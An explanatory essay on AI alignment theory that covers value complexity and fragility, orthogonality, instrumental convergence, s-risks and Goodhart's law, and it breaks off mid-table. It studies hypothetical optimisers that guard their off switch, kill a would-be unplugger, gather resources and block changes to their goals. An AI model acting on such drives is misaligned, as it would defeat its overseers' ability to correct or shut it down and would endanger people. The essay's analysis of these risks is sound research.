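# The complexity of human values and whether a misaligned optimiser would harm people as a side effect

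## The two questions and the terms they need

AI alignment studies how to give artificial intelligence systems goals that match what people care about. Many alignment theorists think this is hard because human values are complex. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a goal that an AI could safely follow without further human advice would have to contain a large amount of information. If they are right, a powerful AI whose makers got its goal wrong will probably have a goal that involves neither helping nor harming people. A goal of making the world as bad as possible would require just as much information, so an AI is unlikely to end up with one by accident. Theorists disagree about what an AI that is indifferent to people would do. Their arguments concern three easily confused losses: people might die, people or other minds might suffer, and a good future might never come about.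 For example, an AI could kill everyone painlessly, or it could leave everyone alive in a world that never improves.

### Optimisers and utility functions

An optimiser is a system that searches for and takes the actions that best achieve some goal. A chess program is a familiar example, since it looks through the moves open to it and plays the one with the best prospects. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a more capable relative, a robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Its goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Because actions have uncertain results, the robot compares them by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

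EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the outcomes it might have, and U(o) is the number of games won in that outcome. Suppose the robot would win 1,000 games in a year of unbroken play, but there is a one in ten chance that its owner unplugs it on the first day. If it ignores the plug, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000, or 900 wins. If guarding the plug removes the danger but takes time in which the robot would have won 20 games, that plan scores 980. The robot therefore guards the plug because doing so scores higher, not because it fears death. To say that an optimiser "wants" something for its own sake means only that its utility function scores that thing highly.

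The standard example of an indifferent optimiser is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He supposed that well-meaning programmers might create it by making a big mistake when designing its goals, and that it would turn first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. Its utility function counts only paperclips, so two worlds with the same number of paperclips get the same score, even if people thrive in one and are extinct in the other. Despite this indifference, a plan for making paperclips has to deal with people, because they own the steel and can reach the off switch.

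This is an idealisation. Bostrom remarked that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no single top goal, and actual AI systems may fit the definition only loosely.

### Intelligence, goals and instrumental reasons

The orthogonality thesis, set out in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. It answers the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the Earth would be too clever to spend it on paperclips. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom replies similarly to people who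 believe in objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. A machine might lack whatever it takes to grasp those facts and still plan brilliantly. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely developers are to build them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both in theory and in physical reality.

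Very different final goals can require the same intermediate steps. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls these steps "drives", meaning tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goal unaltered, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an optimiser with the modest goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to check and recheck its count, as long as it didn't have to sacrifice anything it valued. But expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily gather resources or whose rivals already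 hold them, and Bostrom conceded that the strategic situation among several superintelligences is poorly understood. He mentions where people fit in only in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

### Four kinds of outcome

V is the function that would rank all outcomes exactly as human values do, if such a function exists. Its opposite, −V, ranks them in reverse, so the best outcome under −V is the worst by human values. Most earlier writing on superintelligence had treated extinction as the worst case. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) objected that a future can have negative value as well as zero value. The possible outcomes fall into four groups, depending on whether their value is zero or negative and whether the optimiser is aiming at the harm.

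| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Good by human lights | A superintelligence with the philanthropic goal that Bostrom recommends ends disease and poverty and gives everyone a significant share of the benefits |
| Empty of value | A paperclip maximiser fills space with factories in which nothing feels anything |
| Bad as a by-product | An optimiser builds vast numbers of worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to steer them, a possibility that Sotala and Gloor raise |
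| Bad by design | A small error turns a system that maximises V into one that maximises −V, also a case from Sotala and Gloor |

"Empty of value" describes only the final outcome. Reaching it might involve killing eight billion people, which would be a catastrophe whatever came afterward. A future can also be empty of value without human extinction. Sotala and Gloor use the term "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity survives while an AI runs everything by values that all present-day people would consider worthless. What Bostrom called a "false utopia" is closer to the good outcomes. It is a world that looks desirable to us now but in which people have permanently lost something essential to their flourishing.

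Ethical theories disagree about how bad an empty future would be. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, may regard a universe that is never settled as an enormous waste. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, doubts that positive value exists, and so doubts that its absence is a disaster. He distinguishes the risks of extinction, missing positive value and suffering but weighs them in relation to one another, partly because trying to reduce one can make another worse.

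### How harm can relate to a goal

An optimiser can harm people as its goal, as a means to its goal, or as a side effect. A −V optimiser would hurt people for the sake of hurting them. Omohundro's chess robot might kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, and the death would be a means of staying on. If a paperclip factory poisons the air of the next town, the deaths are a side effect because they do nothing to increase output.

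In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a test for telling means from side effects. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if he were getting the money anyway. The car's destruction was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. By this test, a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off does so intentionally, because it has to stay on to fetch the coffee. The chess robot would also be killing the roboticist intentionally, because it would gain nothing by killing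 him if something else had already stopped him for good.

The test groups harm as an end with harm as a means. The law does too, according to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), since whoever intends a result also intends the steps necessary to reach it. The law can go further and treat a side effect as intended if it was extremely likely. Moral philosophy has a related principle, the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers who kill the same number of civilians, one to break the enemy's will and the other while aiming at a military target. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first and may excuse the second.

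For indifferent optimisers, it is more useful to distinguish harm wanted as an end from all other harm. By-product harm is harm that an optimiser causes while pursuing something else and does not want for its own sake. It includes both the murder of the roboticist and the poisoning of the town. Neither requires a utility function that includes a term for people, and in both cases the optimiser would lose its reason to cause harm if the harmful plan stopped serving its goal, whereas a −V optimiser would never lose that reason.

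Harm used as a means could be difficult to tell from hatred, because an optimiser that needs someone out of the way will look for effective ways to hurt that person and try again if the first attempt fails. By contrast, nobody pursues the townspeople who flee the poisoned air. The border between means and side effect is also blurred. Suppose a paperclip maximiser takes human bodies apart for their atoms. It needs the atoms, not the deaths, so the test that Ward and colleagues propose would class the deaths as a side effect, which seems a strange way to describe dismantling people. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that furthers its purpose. On his account, the dismantled people belong in the same category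 as the roboticist.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Sotala and Gloor essentially define an s-risk, short for suffering risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion lived in torment, that would be 10^16 minds, more than a million times the present human population. A future in which nearly everyone thrives could therefore still contain suffering on this scale, and Knutsson counts such mixed futures as s-risks. Human extinction alone is not an s-risk. Factory farming at its present size is not one either, as Baumann (2018) notes in *A typology of s-risks*, because the term requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. *S-risks*, a talk on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, instead requires suffering that is significant relative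 to the amount one should expect in the future anyway.

The usual division of s-risks comes from Baumann. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal involves a great deal of suffering; his examples include experiments on simulated minds that can feel. Agential, or deliberate, s-risks arise when someone intends harm out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on many planets. If a civilisation had brought the animals there, Baumann would call the s-risk incidental.

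Writers differ on which s-risks count as deliberate. Baumann includes cases where agents threaten to bring about the worst outcomes to make an opponent yield, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* includes AIs for which suffering is only an instrumental goal. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also includes harm that stems from indifference to other groups, which would be incidental under Baumann's wording. By-product harm therefore includes both the incidental s-risks that an optimiser might cause and the deliberate ones in which suffering is a tool, such as torture used as leverage in a conflict.

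### The two questions

Theorists hold that specifying human values (V) is harder than avoiding their opposite (−V). V and −V contain the same information, so anyone who could write down one could get the other by reversing the sign. Sotala and Gloor think that full alignment may require getting a very large number of details right, while a goal that only keeps an AI from causing vast suffering seems much easier to supply. Yet they also warn that a system which already represents V is only a small change away from maximising −V. Hitting −V by accident may therefore become easier as developers get closer to V.

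The other question is what an indifferent optimiser would do to people and other minds. Instrumental convergence gives it reasons to take resources that people depend on and to stop anyone who might interfere. Whether killing people would serve those ends better than sparing them depends on what the optimiser would gain and lose in each case. If it did kill them, it might then fill the world with minds it created, some of them able to suffer.

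## Why human values are thought to take so much information to state

If human values are hard to give to an AI because they contain so much information, there has to be a way of measuring how much. Theorists use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here *x* is the object as a string of symbols, *U* is a fixed programming language, and *p* ranges over the programs that print *x* and stop. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would print it. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as the coin tosses, but a short program computes them. No general method exists for finding the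 shortest program, so failing to compress a string doesn't prove that it is incompressible.

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short description captures what people value. In Arbital's more exact version, developers have no reliable way to write an AI's goal as a short program and still get enough of the value the future could hold, if the AI gets no further advice from people. "Enough" might mean 90% or even 20% of that value.

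The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle how much information human values take to state. Even if paperclip maximisers are possible, developers could just write down a good goal if it were hardly longer than a paperclip maximiser's. Complexity of value is the further claim that they can't, even if AIs have no natural leaning toward bad behaviour. Arbital contrasts goodness with truth-finding, where a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, work for all factual questions. This is why human brains, which natural selection shaped to answer questions such as which snakes are poisonous, could later discover general relativity. If goodness has no similarly small set of principles, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of problem may behave badly on a fourth.

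### The burning building

The thesis comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind and understands no English. Its user sets the probability of a reset after each possible outcome, and outcomes with lower reset probabilities become more likely. Suppose the user tosses a fair coin and sets the reset probability to 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The odds then move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

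Suppose your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in after her. You show the pump her photograph and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. You add a clause against scattering the building's materials over a wide area, but this time she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You might also have to rule out the walls crumbling until she is no longer inside a building, and a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire.

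Yudkowsky gives further cases that each require another condition. If you specify that your mother must live, she may survive with terrible burns. If you add that she must be uninjured, a giant purple monster could carry her out and leave her traumatised. If you add peace of mind, a wormhole could drop her on a desert island, far from everyone she knows. The specification must also cover what you would sacrifice to save her. You would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog, but you wouldn't trade a stranger's life for hers. It would also have to cover whether you would give up every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it would matter if she had only eighteen months to live.

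The list doesn't end because each clause forbids one event, and countless other events would be just as bad. You recognise each failure by standards that you never wrote down. A firefighter shares most of them and would never think of blowing up the building. Similarly, *Value is complex and fragile* points out that nobody has to tell a human cook to leave squid and gamma radiation out of a cake. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He accepted that a morality is finite, because a finite brain produces all its judgements, but a full statement of it could still be very long.

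That conclusion is a little too strong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) argued that a safe wish need only include the values that outrank it. This saves very little when the wish is trivial, since nearly every value outranks it. How strongly the pump changes the odds matters more. Suppose that firefighters are a million times more likely than an explosion to get your mother out. If the pump resets 99% of the time when the firefighters do it and 1% of the time when an explosion does, the explosion's relative odds improve 99-fold, but the firefighters are still about 10,000 times more likely. The explosion becomes more likely only if the pump raises its relative odds more than a millionfold. An incomplete wish is therefore most dangerous when a powerful device is used to fulfil it.

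### Selection for one thing, desires for many

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation of why people want so many things. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he asked why selection didn't produce creatures that want only this. Such creatures would never invent condoms, and they would eat only because starving animals leave no descendants.

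Yudkowsky argues that natural selection couldn't redesign brains from scratch. Animal brains had no concept of fitness, and even humans have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. Selection instead gave animals rewards for things they could detect and that usually led to more descendants, such as fatty food, sex, nests and allies. When human ancestors became able to plan ahead, they used this ability to get the same rewards, which was a much smaller change than replacing those rewards with a single goal. The result was what he calls "a thousand shards of desire", and people pursue what they desire whether or not it leads to children.

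*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* illustrates the gap between human values and genetic fitness with a thought experiment. It asks whether you would agree to die if something made of your atoms then did everything possible to spread your genes. Someone who cared only about fitness would readily agree. Human values also don't seem to derive from one another. *Fake Utility Functions* points out that a mother doesn't need moral philosophy to work out that she should love her daughter.

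The argument is good evidence that people have many separate motives. It doesn't show which of those motives people would keep after careful thought, and it includes no estimate of how long a full description would be.

### Trying to get by with one value

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Many people have hoped to reduce all of these to one motive. Someone who believes that only happiness matters, for example, might say that people want freedom because it makes them happy. According to Arbital, this reduction fails once an optimiser is powerful enough to choose among all the ways of producing happiness. A weak happiness maximiser might give people a little more freedom, but a powerful one would make a vast number of brains and set them all to maximum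 happiness.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) tests several moral theories on an imaginary "Golem Genie", which enforces any principle literally and with overwhelming power. If asked to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the same moment forever. If pleasure is defined more carefully, as the "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, the genie could alter people's brains so that they feel the greatest possible pleasure while lying motionless on the ground. If asked to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If asked to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only what is easy to provide. A rule against harming humans gives it no guidance when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

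Arbital gives the example of trying to explain to an AI which kinds of happiness are worthwhile. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. When told that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds information that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

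The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a more sophisticated proposal, that machines should recognise human happiness and pursue it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might cover the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard's reply, which appears in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), was that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human faces, voices and body language better than people do, and that tiny smileys would not fool it. He may have been right about the smileys, but a system that good would contain a great deal of information about people, so his goal was simple only when stated in English. *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) makes the general point that sentences like "make people happy" can't describe the values a safe AI would need.

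When Yudkowsky published *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* in 2011, one critic accepted that a good goal would be complex but doubted that anyone had denied it, since even Hibbard had complex goals in mind. Yet scholars do still propose single values. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye argue that organised complexity has value in itself and could be the basis of an ethics for any intelligent being, including machines.

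Yudkowsky had already answered a similar idea in *Fake Utility Functions*. He imagined someone claiming that a complexity maximiser would protect the love between parents and children because such relationships are complex. The maximiser would protect them only if it could find nothing more complex to replace them with. The person making this claim also praises complexity for preserving parental love, which someone who valued only complexity would not do.

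These failures can't rule out every simple principle, so Arbital adds a general argument based on counting. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes but fewer than 2^7920 programs shorter than 990 bytes, so fewer than one string in 10^24 can be produced by a program that short. If V were like a string picked at random, compressing it even slightly would be almost impossible. However, V came from a process that follows physical laws, and such a process can have a short description, as the one that generates the digits of pi does. The argument puts the burden of proof on people who propose a simple principle, but it doesn't establish how long V is.

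### Reflection and simple values

The computer engineer Wei Dai agreed that human motives are complex but doubted that human values are. Philosophers say that people reach reflective equilibrium when they have adjusted their particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. In *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, Dai suggested that people in this state might dismiss many evolved desires as mere habits, much as a gambling addict might disown the urge to gamble. For example, he sometimes wished that he got bored less easily, and he saw no clear reason to want a future with boredom in it.

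One participant in the discussion replied that few people would agree to lose boredom or sympathy for others. Another argued that very few possible value systems are simple, so expecting a brain's contents to reduce to one of them is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. A third answered that much of mathematics is simple, so someone would have to show that minds are more like air than like mathematics. Another reply was that many values give people a reason to keep them. People who love their families, for example, have a reason not to argue themselves out of that love. But false beliefs can also give people a reason to keep them.

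Committed hedonists are the hardest people to answer, because the genie examples depend on a revulsion they don't share. They can approve of a universe of tiny blissful minds. But before they could program an AI, they would still have to settle many details, such as whether a program feels ten times as much pleasure if it stores a number ten times as large, whether the AI should maximise total or average pleasure, and what it should do if the universe is infinite. One participant replied that this shows only that all value systems are complicated, and that human values might be no more complicated than a precise form of hedonism. Dai thought a convinced utilitarian might reasonably spend a few decades looking for the exact formula. His opponent noted that utilitarians had made little progress on such details in 60 years, and Dai answered that until recently they had had little reason to try.

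Dai's objection shows that the evolutionary argument doesn't prove that values are complex. But the objection doesn't give developers a short goal to use now, and a formula that satisfied hedonists would be a disaster by most other people's values. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) adds that even complex values could lead to a simple future. This might happen if someone cared about many things but cared about one so much more than the rest that it decided everything on a cosmic scale.

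### Pointing to values instead of listing them

A short phrase can refer to something very large. "Every book in the British Library" is only six words, and a goal could refer to V just as briefly, as "whatever these people would want on reflection". Yudkowsky proposed a goal of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would agree that they wanted if they knew more and had thought longer. The complexity thesis doesn't count against this proposal, because Arbital limits the thesis to goals that state directly what to pursue. This excludes AIs that work out what people mean or ask when they are unsure. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of Yudkowsky's paper, recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and then refine them through reflection.

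A pointer to human values can be short only if the reader already knows a lot. The conditional complexity K(V | m) is the length of the shortest program that produces V for a machine that already has *m*. If *m* is a good model of humanity, K(V | m) might be small even though K(V) is large. The program would still have to identify the people in the model, tell their wants from their passing impulses, and tell reflection from brainwashing. Arbital reports that nobody knows a simple rule for inferring people's true values from observations of them. A careless rule could be disastrous, as with the genie that satisfied people's desires by rewriting them.

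In principle, a tiny program might rerun evolution until it found a species similar to humans, then read off that species' values. V would then have a low Kolmogorov complexity in the strict sense. Arbital sets this case aside because the program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. The thesis is therefore about short descriptions that developers could find and safely use, which makes it weaker than a claim about K(V) and easier to defend.

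A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* suggested a genie whose only goal is to interpret instructions correctly, and which would learn what it needed to know about morality by asking questions and doing research. A critic replied that the genie would have to model the speaker's whole mind, which is more complicated than morality alone. This isn't a problem if the genie can build the model itself. But as the first commenter acknowledged, an AI may understand something without having any motive to act on it. In a 2024 note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values, and that his argument was about what goals it would need to have. Giving an AI a goal that refers to human values without spelling them out works only if the AI actually pursues those values, and whether training can ensure this is a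 separate question.

### Whether there is one V

All these arguments assume that V exists, but people's preferences may not fit any single ranking. Muehlhauser and Helm cite work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble. When the researchers described the same certain outcome to another group as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. Different people's desires also conflict, and an AI can't satisfy both sides. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought we deceive ourselves when we believe that we know what we want and merely struggle to express it, because "our goals themselves are ambiguous."

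Reflection might remove some of these inconsistencies, but people might still end up with different values. In the discussion of *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, one participant said he would start by protecting his values against simplification, whereas Dai might start by weakening those protections. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares ethics to drawing a curve through a set of points that represent our intuitions. People who always trust their intuitions will draw a curve that bends to reach every point, and will have no compact description of their "true values". Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether most people with power would come to understand and pursue the good under favourable conditions. If they would, even a dictator might bring about a mostly great future, and it would matter less whose values a pointer referred to.

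If there is no single V, the amount of information it contains has no exact value. The developers' task might then be easier, because many rankings could be acceptable and they would need only one. But they would also have to decide how to settle conflicts between people, which takes information too.

A commenter on the Arbital article doubted that the precise degree of complexity matters much. He argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, they wouldn't be ready to commit forever to one exact definition of that goal. The reply was that the degree of complexity matters a great deal for everyday tasks, such as having an AI paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars. If a simple rule could separate good outcomes from catastrophes in such cases, people could use AI for limited tasks while still deciding what they ultimately valued.

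## What happens when a stated goal is almost right

Fragility of value is the thesis that strongly optimising a slightly wrong version of human values, such as one that leaves out a little of what people value, loses nearly all the value. Complexity of value is a separate claim about how much information a good goal contains. The page on complexity of value at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, compares human values to a phone number, since dialling nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. A phone number is fragile even though its ten digits contain only about 33 bits. A photograph of your friend may contain millions of bits, but you would still recognise her if a tenth of the pixels were black. So even if human values are as complex as Yudkowsky believes, they could tolerate small errors, as the photograph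 does.

### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued for the title's claim by imagining a mind that had nearly all human values but lacked boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time, because by its standards the billionth repetition is worth as much as the first, and anything different is worth slightly less.

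Another mind might value the feelings that people enjoy but not the events those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might value everything except experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether this last case was possible, because consciousness still confused him. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities so important that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. He didn't think every omission would do that much damage.

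Yudkowsky rejected the objection that a superintelligence would get bored with its goal, or notice that the goal was pointless and change it. He argued that an efficient optimiser explores only for as long as it expects to find something better, and then keeps using the best option it has found. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful habit into a desire, but an optimiser without that desire has no reason to give itself one. Other people find it narrow-minded to insist on human values and would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with strange pursuits. Yudkowsky would too, but he pointed out that this openness is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser wouldn't act on it.

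These cases concern the loss of a good future. None of them involves pain, and the mind without boredom might keep people alive in an endless loop of bliss. Readers have to judge how much each future is worth.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable or stated goal used in place of the intended one. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

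Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* and Manheim and Garrabrant's later paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), divide the law into four forms. Suppose a government wants children to be well educated and uses test scores as its proxy. In the regressional form, the school with the highest scores probably had good luck as well as good teaching, so its teaching is likely to be less exceptional than its scores. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Schools that practise for tests a little may teach well, but a school that does nothing else might get the highest scores. In the causal form, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. If children with many books at home get better scores because their parents love reading, posting books to every household would achieve little. The adversarial form involves people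 with aims of their own, such as teachers who correct their pupils' answers to earn a bonus.

The argument that human value is fragile depends most on the extremal form of Goodhart's law. People have seen their proxies agree with their values only in a fairly ordinary range of situations. A superintelligence could bring about outcomes far outside that range, where the two may no longer agree.

### Leaving something out

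Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a result about goals that omit something. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's true utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an optimiser can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The developers give the optimiser a proxy Ũ that mentions only J of the attributes, and it looks for the state that will

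maximise Ũ(s₁, …, s_J) subject to C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0, where J < L

Here *C* measures how far a state exceeds the available resources. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a better score.

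Driving an omitted attribute to its lowest possible value need not be a disaster, because that value might be tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds a condition on true utility: pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level. Then, for any level of utility, however terrible, optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility to that level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens with any proxy that leaves something out, whatever route the optimiser takes. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, meaning that the benefit from spending another unit of resources on an attribute must shrink toward zero as the attribute grows.

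Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The best balance would give each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If diversity and well-being drop to zero, revenue and engagement can reach about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1.

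### How the shape of V changes the loss

The size of the loss depends on how V combines the things people care about. Suppose an optimiser divides a budget of 9 among three goods, and its proxy omits the third. If V is the sum of the goods' logarithms, the best division is 3 each, which makes V 3 × ln 3, or about 3.30. But the optimiser moves resources from the third good to the other two. If the third can fall to 0.01, the others get 4.495 each, and V falls to about −1.60. If V is instead the sum of the goods' square roots, the third good can fall to 0, and V drops only from 5.20 to 4.24.

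Logarithms and square roots use different scales, so it is fairer to compare how large a budget, divided evenly, would be as good as the optimiser's choice.

| V | Even split of 9 | After optimising the proxy | Equally good budget, split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms | 3.30 | −1.60 | 1.76 |
| Sum of square roots | 5.20 | 4.24 | 6.00 |

With logarithms, the omission is as bad as losing four-fifths of the budget, and it gets worse if the third good can fall further. If the third good falls to 0.0001, the result is no better than an evenly divided budget of 0.38. Even cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers V by 2.28 while raising the proxy by just 0.02. With square roots, the omission is never worse than losing a third of the budget.

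Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the goods together, so lacking any one good ruins the whole outcome. Yudkowsky's claim about boredom has this form, because he thinks no amount of happiness can make up for a total lack of variety. Someone who thinks an endlessly repeated joy is worth, say, four-fifths as much as a varied life has values closer to a sum of square roots. The theorem can't show which of them is right.

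The two versions of the ruinous V also differ in how low they can go. The product of the goods falls from 27 to 0.2 and can never go below zero, while the sum of logarithms can fall without limit. Someone whose V is the product would prefer an even chance of the best and worst of these outcomes to a guaranteed 2 units of each good, because the gamble averages 13.6 and the safe option gives 8. Someone whose V is the sum of logarithms would refuse the gamble, because it averages 0.85 and the safe option gives 2.08. Which version fits better depends on whether losing a good entirely would leave the world empty (the product) or make it terrible (the logarithms).

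Sven Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem excludes every V with a lowest possible value. That would exclude the product, even though leaving something out is just as ruinous when V is a product. He also notes that optimising an incomplete proxy can improve on the present. In his example, V is happiness plus beauty, and an optimiser that maximises only happiness produces about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. This is worse than starting with 3 units of each, but better than starting with 2 of each.

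Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose the proxy omits some good, the world now has more than the minimum of that good, and every possible world with only the minimum would be worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy will then eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition seems plausible for goods such as human survival or freedom from torture, but it doesn't imply that the harm will be unlimited.

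Developers might also be able to correct a proxy before it does much damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly update the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time, as long as the optimiser works slowly and doesn't waste resources. Neth replies that people often leave things out because they can't measure them, in which case they may not know what to add. The optimiser would also have to let people change its goal, and a superintelligence might have an instrumental reason to prevent this.

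### Putting too much in

A proxy can also fail by rewarding something people want only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can either stay at an intermediate step or go on to the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in a state that earns almost nothing. If, for example, the goal's reward is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 turns, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per turn. If the designers mistakenly reward the intermediate step with 5 per turn, the agent earns far more by staying there forever. The proxy's reward for the goal is still twenty times its reward for the step, and the proxy is correct about everything else.

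The error is small in any one turn, but the agent can collect the mistaken reward again and again. A person who saves money for a happy retirement and then can't stop saving makes a similar mistake. The agent example was designed to show how badly a small error can turn out, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

### When extra optimisation is useless and when it does harm

Even a proxy that includes everything may measure some of it inaccurately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

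M = G + ξ

where *G* is the true goal and ξ is the error. They imagine choosing from a large set of options and keeping only those with the highest M. As the selection gets stricter, the outcome depends mainly on the tails of G and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Under a normal distribution, an error ten times the typical size almost never happens. Under a power law, huge errors are rare but do occur, so an option with an astonishing score may simply have an astonishing error.

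| True goal | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | G rises, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal | G keeps rising, though M and G slowly become uncorrelated among the top options |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | G rises, then falls back to the level of a random choice |
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thinner tail | M becomes an excellent guide to G |

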